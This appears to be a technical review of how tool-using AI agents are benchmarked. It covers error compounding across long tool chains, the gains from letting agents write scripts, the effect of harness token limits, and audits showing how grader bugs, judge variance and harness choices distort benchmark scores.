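An agent that gets step 3 wrong will usually get step 4 wrong too, even if it makes no new mistake. To count only new errors, evaluators can replace the agent's history with a correct one before each step. In the shop example, an agent that had picked order 9048 would be given a history showing 9052 as the newest order, and would then have to fetch the order record. Any mistake at this point must be new. Evaluators can then run the same agent on its own history and compare the two scores to see how much its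 earlier mistakes lower its score.

In August 2026, Noorain and colleagues made this comparison for five open-weight models. Each of their tools takes a number and returns another. The agent has to choose the next tool based on whether its current number is odd or even, then pass the number to that tool. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over all the steps in chains of each length. The last column shows what compounding would give if every step succeeded as often as it does when the history is correct.

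| Steps in the chain | Correct history | Own history | Expected from compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 59.2% | 59% |
| 4 | 60.0% | 36.5% | 33% |
| 6 | 57.2% | 17.9% | 21% |
| 8 | 54.3% | 17.4% | 15% |

The model's accuracy falls only moderately as chains grow if it is given a correct history. In six-step chains, its accuracy is 69% lower with its own history than with a correct one. The drop was 68% for ALLaM 2 7B, another small model, and 19% for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen3.6 27B made no errors in 298 steps, so its results can't show how a bad call affects later steps.

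The compounding model fits Llama 3.1 8B well partly because this scoring gives no credit for any step after the first mistake. When Noorain and colleagues instead checked whether each step was correct given the number the agent had at that point, an earlier mistake reduced accuracy by only 15% for Llama 3.1 8B and 32% for ALLaM. Both estimates are imprecise (the 89% intervals are 2 to 27% and 7 to 50%), but they suggest that most of the loss comes from correct steps applied to a wrong number. The rest would be a real decline in performance after an error, much like self-conditioning.

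Scoring an agent with a correct history hides whether it can recover from its own mistakes. Suppose the shop agent picks order 9048, fetches the record, sees from the date that it is the wrong order, and returns to the list to find 9052. Evaluators who had replaced 9048 with 9052 would not see this recovery, and would give the same score to an agent that never checks its choices. They would also miss an agent's tendency to repeat its own errors. To measure either behavior, they have to let the agent continue from its mistake and grade the final result.

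Recovery from errors should be tested separately, because agents are often bad at it. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave agents tools with faults such as timeouts, renamed fields and conflicting answers, but always left some way to reach the right result. The best of 12 models succeeded on 51.3% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 on 45.3%. Many of the failed runs succeeded when the agents got hints about how to recover, so the agents could often carry out a repair they had not thought of. But the faults came from the tools, and agents may find their own mistakes easier or harder to notice.

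### Restating earlier values

In one test, Maekawa and colleagues made every function in FuncBenchGen return its result together with a list of all the values the agent had obtained so far. GPT-5's success rate rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. The list contained nothing new, so some of GPT-5's failures without it probably came from losing track of information that was already in its context.

The size of the gain is uncertain. The test used only puzzles with five functions, and its settings imply 80 runs of each version, with 50 successes before the change and 65 after. The 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly 14 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gained little or did slightly worse. The list may also have helped GPT-5 by making it obvious which values were still missing, since most of the model's faulty calls used values it did not yet have.

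Sinha and colleagues got an improvement by doing nearly the opposite, removing all but the last few turns from the history. This also removed most of the model's earlier mistakes. The method works for a running total because the model needs only the latest total. In a tool chain, the agent may need a customer number from the first call again at the fortieth, so keeping a short list of earlier values is safer than deleting old results.

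### Letting the agent write a script

Normally, an agent copies a value such as "417" from one result into the next request. If it can write and run code, it can instead store the first result in a variable, pass that variable to the next tool, and loop through hundreds of records without reading them one by one. This code is much like the oracle script for the shop task, except that the agent has to write it from the customer's request.

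*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this helps, using 323 tasks written for simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting planner. One task is to find the friends who played with the user in the last 30 days and meet two other conditions, then mark the closest one as a favorite. A run passes only if the final database is exactly right. Each model attempted every task three times with ordinary tool calls and three times with the option of writing Python that calls the same tools.

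The main results are not ideal for comparing the two settings. Most of the scores with scripts are multiples of 1/284 instead of 1/323, so they apparently cover fewer tasks. Zheng and colleagues also compared 12 models on the same 265 tasks in both settings. These are six of them, with results in percent:

| Model | Average success, calls only | Average success, with scripts | Solved all three times, calls only | Solved all three times, with scripts |
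|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.3 | 79.9 | 52.5 | 66.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 71.5 | 75.8 | 56.6 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.8 | 75.3 | 56.6 | 64.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.6 | 69.9 | 46.0 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.0 | 59.1 | 24.2 | 36.6 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 48.6 | 50.7 | 33.2 | 27.9 |

Scripts raised the average success rate of all 12 models but made Seed 2.1 Pro less consistent. Even Claude Opus 4.8 solved only 66.0% of the tasks in all three attempts (68.7% in the main results). Its average success rate was 79.9%, so if its attempts had failed independently, it would have solved only 51% of the tasks all three times. It must therefore tend to fail the same tasks each time, and more attempts would not help much with those.

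With a script, the model no longer has to copy values through its own text, and it does much less of the counting, filtering and repeated lookup itself. The agent still has to understand the request, choose the tools and know which field matters. If it sorts the orders by shipping date when the customer meant the order date, the script will pass the wrong order number to every later call without raising an error. The results only loosely fit this division between the script's work and the agent's. The average gain was 10.6 points on tasks with several filter conditions and 7.6 points on tasks that depend on an exact threshold or ranking.

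Scripts also cut the average number of separate tool calls per task from about 60 to 16, which leaves less text in the context. E-Bench cannot measure how much of the gain comes from the shorter context and how much from accurate copying. It also grades changes to a database, so it tests retrieval only indirectly.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, August 2026) compared scripts with ordinary tool calls for 14 models. On a general set of 309 tasks, 11 of the models did at least as well with scripts. The paper reports that the advantage of scripts grows with the length of the chain, reaching 18.8 points for chains of 12 calls or more. But in its separate test of 52 chains, six models did better with scripts, seven did worse and one did the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.5% with ordinary calls to 73.1% with scripts, which contradicts the paper's claim that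 all five Claude models did at least as well with scripts in every test.

These chains could hardly have shown the main benefit of a script, because the tools return only the arguments they receive and no retrieved value passes from one tool to the next. For example, one task asks for the circumference of a circle with radius 7, then for the perimeter of a square whose side is that circumference. The circle tool returns "7", so the model has to calculate 43.98 itself and put it into the second call. This limitation may be why scripts helped much less consistently here than in E-Bench.

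In the same test, GPT-4.1's score fell from 98.1% with ordinary calls to 40.4% with scripts, because it often wrote the characters for a line break instead of starting a new line. A syntax error like this stops the whole script, so none of its calls run.

### Calls, hops and context

Longer chains usually have more calls, more dependent hops and a longer context, and most benchmarks increase all three together. Some of the tests above come closer to separating them:

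| Test | What increases | What stays the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuncBenchGen with ten functions | Dependent hops | Number of required calls | GPT-5 falls from nearly 90% to under 30% |
| Independent lookups (Patel and colleagues) | Number of calls | No call depends on another | Claude Sonnet 5 makes every call when it needs 70, but never when it needs 100 |
| Running total with a correct history (Sinha and colleagues) | Turns and context | No earlier errors | The largest models stay nearly perfect at turn 100 |

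Claude Sonnet 5 fails because it has to write 100 requests in one response. It made all 100 calls when it used a script, and GPT-5.6 Sol made them all without a script. The running total is an easy test of long context because its turns are very short. Long tool outputs can hurt performance far more, as the tests with PHREEQC and JSON responses showed.

In October 2026, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *ToolBottleneckBench*, found that a limit in the harness can matter more than any of the three. Their agents answer questions from simulated office records. In one test, the facts stay the same but the agent has to follow a longer and longer trail of records to reach them, each giving only the location of the next. Over 20 combinations of model and settings, the success rates were:

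- 2 calls: 91.2%
- 6 calls: 87.5%
- 14 calls: 85.0%
- 30 calls: 0.0%

The decline from 2 to 14 calls corresponds to about 99.4% success per added call, although with 80 runs at each length, the decline could be due to chance. At that rate, agents should have completed about 77% of the 30-call chains. They completed none because each run was limited to 128,000 tokens. Every request includes the history so far, so total token use grows faster than the number of calls. At 30 calls, 69 of the 80 runs went over the limit, and none got past the 23rd call.

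Across the exactly graded runs in the study, 91.5% of failures ended when the agent reached a limit on tokens, calls or turns, or could no longer succeed within the call limit. The agent reached a wrong conclusion in only 5.5% of failures. A graph of accuracy against chain length can therefore mainly reflect the limits set by the harness. Such limits probably do not explain GPT-5's decline in FuncBenchGen, which allowed twice the minimum number of calls. GPT-5's failed runs on 20-function puzzles averaged 23.7 calls, well below the limit of 40.

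Xu and colleagues also let a program follow the trail of records and make the calls. Success on a separate set of 30-call tasks rose by 96.6 points. The average run used about 21,000 tokens instead of 130,000, and the model itself made only 1.2 of the 29.9 calls. The result shows that the models could answer the questions once something else had collected the records, but not that an agent could have written the program, since the researchers wrote it.

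## Audits of τ-bench and other benchmarks: errors in the grader

In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, an October audit of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, Chen (2026) found a mistake involving the function that grades the final database. Such a mistake can make an agent's score much too high, whereas a tight token limit can make it too low.

### Grading the wrong database

The function compares the agent's database with the one that the reference calls produce. It works in four steps:

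1. It computes a hash of the database as the agent left it. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes.
2. It resets the database to its starting state.
3. It makes the reference calls on this database and computes a second hash.
4. It compares the two hashes. The run passes the database check if they match.

The function never restores the agent's version, so the database now holds the reference solution. The function still returns the correct verdict because it computed the first hash before the reset. τ-bench's own runner uses that verdict and does not read the database again, so the fault does not affect its scores.

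Chen's harness scored each run separately after the session had ended, which meant calling the function on a database that already held the reference solution. Suppose a customer asks to cancel order 9052 and the agent cancels 9048 instead:

| | First grading | Second grading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled order when grading starts | 9048 | 9052 |
| Cancelled order after the reference calls | 9052 | 9052 |
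| Verdict | Fail | Pass |

An agent that does nothing also passes the second time. Chen confirmed this with a run in which the agent changed no data and only said goodbye. The audit describes the error as an integration failure, because the benchmark's function has an unsafe side effect that Chen's harness did not allow for when it read the database again.

### What the correction changed

Chen had already collected 4,320 runs, in which four agents attempted 30 retail tasks under various conditions. Running the agents again would not have reproduced those runs, because the provider offered no fixed model versions. Chen therefore replayed the recorded tool calls on a clean database and graded the result. All 33,402 tool results matched the originals character for character. Chen kept the original verdicts for the 137 runs that had stopped at the step limit, since the error could not have affected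 them.

After the correction, the number of runs that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883. The success rate, which also depends on the text of the agent's replies, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. 1,244 runs changed from success to failure, and none changed from failure to success.

| Agent's model | Original success | Corrected success | Original rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
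| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 4 | 4 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's original lead of 0.3 points could have been due to chance. After the correction, it was 8.8 points behind Qwen3.7-Plus (95% interval 2.0 to 15.6). The two leading Qwen models scored too closely to rank, and 30 tasks served through one provider are limited evidence for ranking models. But someone using the original scores to choose an agent would probably have picked one of the weaker ones.

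An oracle script that only reads data can't cause this error, because it leaves the database unchanged. A script that also makes changes should run on a separate copy.

### Checks for a grader

Chen proposes eight checks, which treat the grader as a program that needs tests of its own:

- Grading must not change the data.
- Grading the same run twice must give the same verdict.
- The order in which runs are graded must not matter.
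- If the grader crashes, it must restore the data and report the error.
- After a session ends, the database must still hold what the agent left.
- Doing nothing must fail, and so must saying the required words without making the required changes.
- The reference solution must pass.
- An accepted alternative spelling must pass.

Chen tested the checks by putting deliberate errors into three graders, two from τ-bench (retail and airline) and one written for the test. The errors were of seven types, including passing every run and ignoring the database. In 57 cases the altered grader behaved measurably differently from the correct one, and the checks caught 54 of them. They raised no false alarms on the repaired grader. In 15 cases, the rule that doing nothing must fail was the only one to expose the error.

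The checks found 54 of the 57 errors. The three they missed were the same error in each grader, code that hides its own crash. The crash check works only when a crash is visible, so it recorded the test as not applicable. Because Chen designed all the errors, this result does not estimate how many unknown errors the checks would find. An attempt to apply the checks to a second benchmark failed because an outside harness could not reconstruct the correct final state.

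A benchmark that scores reported values can use much simpler versions of these checks. In the shop example, a blank answer should score 0 and the oracle script's values should score 1. An answer of "84.5" should get credit for the total, and "9048" should get none for the order number.

Even a sound grader depends on the benchmark's tools working as described. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, compared 34 data-changing tools with their descriptions and confirmed seven defects. One tool in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, is supposed to add mobile data only to active phone lines. The code that enforces this was disabled, so the tool added 40 GB to a suspended line. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers the defect. A car-rental tool in another benchmark includes the end time in its success message but never stores it.

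The most serious case is MedAgentBench, which uses simulated patient records. When the agent tries to change a record, the tool returns "executed successfully" without changing anything, and the grader counts this message as evidence of the change. The benchmark's paper documents this simplification, but the agent is not told about it. An oracle script that took its true values from the same faulty tool would not expose a fault like this, because it would get the same wrong result as the agent.

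### 92 rejected verdicts in four benchmarks

Chen's audit concerns one function. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, published in July 2026, Jay Vaghasiya and colleagues had three experts review 496 complete runs from four benchmarks. The experts read the requests, tool calls, results, data changes and final answers, which took about 11 minutes per run. They rejected 92 of the official verdicts:

| Benchmark | How it grades | Runs | Verdicts rejected | Share |
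|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Database and text checks | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge with a list of facts | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Comparison of calls and simulated data | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge with criteria it generates | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
| All | | 496 | 92 | 18.5% |

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is a widely used test of whether models write correct tool calls. In its longer conversations, the grader compares the simulated data with an expected state. It failed some good runs because of differences in punctuation or in fields unrelated to the request.

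In τ²-Bench, Vaghasiya and colleagues found eight false failures and three false passes, which together made the agent's score about 4.5 points too low. They don't separate the two kinds of error for the other three benchmarks, so readers can't tell whether the errors raised or lowered those scores.

One false failure occurred on a retrieval task. A customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and know the total cost of their other upcoming flights. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly reported $708. The database was correct and the agent had taken all five expected actions, but the grader required the text "1628", a total that included reservations the customer was cancelling. The reference value was wrong, so a more flexible comparison would not have helped.

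In one of the false passes, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without making the returns. The run passed because the grader checked for an unchanged database. This example is less clear-cut, since leaving the database unchanged would be correct if the shop's rules forbade the returns.

Some of the 12 disagreements on MCP-Atlas may come from its pass mark. The experts judged whether the agent had met the user's goal, but MCP-Atlas passes an answer even if it misses one fact in four. The benchmarks' error rates are also hard to compare, because each comes from a single model and the τ²-Bench runs used a different model from the rest.

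Chen also summarizes Gao and Zhou's audit of τ³-bench, a later version of τ-bench. In 24 of 300 retail runs, the score disagreed with the recorded actions. When records are incomplete, Gao and Zhou report a range instead of one score. For example, if 60 of 100 runs passed and 10 can't be decided from the evidence, they report a score of 60 to 70%.

### What wrong verdicts do to a comparison

Let *s* be an agent's true success rate, *f* the share of successful runs that the grader fails, and *p* the share of failed runs that it passes. Then:

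- observed score = *s*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *s*)*p*

If two agents have the same *f* and *p*, it follows that:

- observed difference = true difference × (1 − *f* − *p*)

If both error rates are 10% and two agents really succeed on 80% and 60% of tasks, their observed scores are 74% and 58%, so the 20-point gap shrinks to 16. In Chen's uncorrected results, *p* was close to 1 for the database check, and three of the four agents scored within about two points of one another.

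*J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of τ-bench, found errors that made the score gap between strong and small models look smaller than it was. Invalid tasks had lowered the scores of strong models, which rose after the tasks were repaired. The scorer had also accepted empty and malformed outputs, which inflated the scores of small models such as Qwen3.5-4B until this was fixed.

The formula no longer holds if the grader makes more mistakes about one agent than another. For example, a strict grader will wrongly fail an agent more often if that agent often takes unusual but valid routes, and this can change the ranking.

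Repairing a task can also change how hard it is. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that the latest version of *Terminal-Bench*, a test of agents that work on a command line, revised 28 tasks. In 16 of them, the instruction and the test did not match. The company Z.ai had earlier repaired such tasks by rewriting the instruction to state what the test checks, while the new version more often loosens the test to accept any correct solution. If the shop's script sorts by order date but the request says only "newest", the designers could add "by order date" to the request or accept either reading. Adding the phrase makes grading easier, but it also makes a decision that the agent would otherwise have to make.

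### How much judges vary

The 23 LiveMCPBench runs mentioned earlier come from Vaghasiya and colleagues' audit. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Every run used the same 95 tasks, agent model, scoring program and judge model, but each time the agent attempted every task again and the judge wrote new criteria before grading. The range therefore combines variation in the agent, the criteria and the judge's verdicts, which the experiment cannot separate.

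The variation is still large. If every task were an independent draw with a 69.4% chance of passing, the standard deviation would be about 4.7 points. It should be smaller in practice, because agents pass some tasks nearly every time and fail others nearly every time. Something, such as a server outage, may therefore have shifted many verdicts together in some runs. Two single runs of this setup can easily differ by 10 points, so a difference of that size between two models would be weak evidence that either is better.

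Studies that grade the same answers repeatedly measure the judge's own variation:

| Study | What the judge decides | Verdicts that change on a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Yorke | Which of two chat answers is better | 21.2% |
| *Pinned and Still Unstable* | Which of two chat answers is better | 6.4% |
| *SkillForgeBench* | Whether a run meets one criterion | 3.3% |

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts. On a rerun, 21.2% of the outcomes changed, but the overall score moved by only about one point because most of the changes cancelled out. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) repeated 50 comparisons ten times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge gave the same verdict every time on 80% of them, and the same model won overall in every run. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents follow written procedures, the judge answered 941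 narrow questions twice, and each set matched a person's answers about 96% of the time.

Checking a reported value against a reference is more like the third task than the first two. But even a 3.3% rate matters if an answer contains many values. If the judge's verdicts varied independently, two gradings of a ten-value answer would disagree on at least one value about 28% of the time. Exact match could then change between gradings even if field accuracy changed little.

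### How the harness changes a score

The harness can change a score before grading begins. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that the harness assembles the model's context, runs the tools, interprets the output, handles errors, shortens long histories and determines when the run ends. The paper cites differences between harnesses of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark.

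The template, which formats the instructions the model receives, must specify the tool-call format that the parser recognizes. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with the template and parser recommended in the documentation for its model family. This pair did not suit the model, which scored 0% on BFCL's simple Python calls. It scored 96% with a matching template and parser. Changing only the template or only the parser recovered none of 200 calls, while changing both recovered 196.

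On τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, the same repair raised the number of executed calls from 0 to 636, but the number of solved tasks only from 7 to 10. Before the repair, the model had therefore passed 6% of the tasks without executing a call, about what an agent that does nothing would score.

Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, added a plain-text list of tools and a required format to the prompt. The share of valid calls from the 7B version of Qwen2.5-Coder rose from 59% to 89%, but the size of the gain is uncertain because each setting had only eight runs. Two other models, Phi-3 and Gemma-3, appeared to score 0% because the serving software rejected their requests before the models ran, and the harness saved each rejection as an ordinary message from the model. Both models responded when the researchers used different serving software.

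Xu and colleagues, whose 30-call chains ran out of tokens, found a similar effect with a limit on the length of each response. In six setups that often hit a limit of 1,024 tokens, showing the agent 128 tools instead of 8 lowered success by 43.7 points. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, it lowered success by 2.7 points. Across the study, the grader labelled 849 failures as errors in choosing a tool, although the agent had not called any tool. In 838 of them, the limit cut off the response before the agent made a call.

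Changing the whole harness can reverse the ranking of two models. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs seven benchmarks in one shared harness. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o's score fell from 61.2% in the original harness to 28.7%, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from 20.0% to 55.7%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's longer outputs caused formatting problems. Since GPT-4o is generally the much stronger model, the new scores may reflect the shared harness more than either model's ability.

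The scores of recent models in well-matched harnesses vary much less. *Harness-Bench* (2026) found gaps of 5.0 to 9.5 points between the best and worst harness for nine models, and a gap of 39.2 points for a Qwen model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 66.5 and 73.1, depending on the harness. *ShellBench* (2026) also found that the harness had little effect on pass rates, but found large differences in behavior. Agents used an average of 500,000 input tokens per run in Claude Code and 192,000 in Pi, a lighter harness.

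Even in a fixed harness, one run is weak evidence of how well an agent performs. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, tested 432 configurations on each of four scientific coding tasks. About 54% of the variation in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration. Among the settings they changed, the information in the prompt mattered most, ahead of the time limit and model size.

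These results are a reason to publish, with any score, the number of executed calls, rejected requests, and responses or runs cut off by a limit. A model with no executed calls may get the same score as a model that calls the wrong tools, but the harness alone may have caused the first model's score.

### Programs, judges and combinations

Grading programs and LLM judges tend to make different mistakes. A program can reject a valid variant of the expected answer, while a judge may accept an unsupported claim or give a different verdict on a rerun. Both can misgrade an answer when the reference value is wrong.

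In direct comparisons, checks written in code have been more accurate than LLM judges on facts that software can inspect. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on agents that operate desktop programs. The code checks agreed with people on 113 of 120 tasks, and an LLM judge agreed on 95. The judge did worst when success depended on details that screenshots don't show. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on office services and other work. Its combined grader found 27 safety violations and 118 failures to recover from errors, of which an LLM judge missed 12 and 15. This comparison favors the combined grader because its findings were the standard.

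Many benchmarks now use both, and the way they combine the two verdicts determines which errors remain:

| Rule | False passes | False failures |
|---|---|---|
| Pass if either the program or the judge accepts | More | Fewer |
| Pass only if both accept | Fewer | More |

VAKRA's check of tool outputs is close to the first rule, because a judge can accept outputs that the program could not match. Tool-Veritas, the benchmark Vaghasiya and colleagues propose after their audit, is close to the second. Its program first checks facts, such as whether a file exists or a database record changed. A judge then assesses only qualities such as the clarity of the reply, and cannot overrule a failed check.

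Tool-Veritas agreed with experts on 401 of 420 runs (95.5%), compared with 81.5% for the four audited benchmarks combined. But its tasks and most of its models were different, and its designers ran the evaluation themselves, so the difference can't be attributed to the grading method alone. All 19 disagreements were false failures, as expected from the second rule.

Those 19 errors were also spread unevenly across models. The experts passed Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 66 of 70 tasks and GPT-4o-mini on 64, while Tool-Veritas passed them on 66 and 58. Tool-Veritas therefore widened the gap between the two models from two tasks to eight, even though it matched the experts' verdicts on more than 95% of runs.

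Other benchmarks use code for some checks and a judge for others, depending on which suits the check. *CLASHarness* (2026), which tests several agents sharing a computer, uses code for 1,147 checks and a judge for 2,137. The two kinds of check ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, and noise in the judge's verdicts changed no model's rank by more than one place. In a retrieval test, a judge could extract the reported values from a prose answer, and a program could then compare them with the expected values.

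Wei and colleagues use a judge to improve the checking code before the benchmark runs. The judge and the code grade the same finished runs on about 15 practice tasks for each application. Where they disagree, the system decides whether the agent or the code was at fault, repairs the code if necessary and grades the saved result again. The final scores come only from the code, so they are repeatable. This method cannot find an error that both graders share. For example, a judge given $1,628 as the right total for the remaining flights would also have rejected $708.
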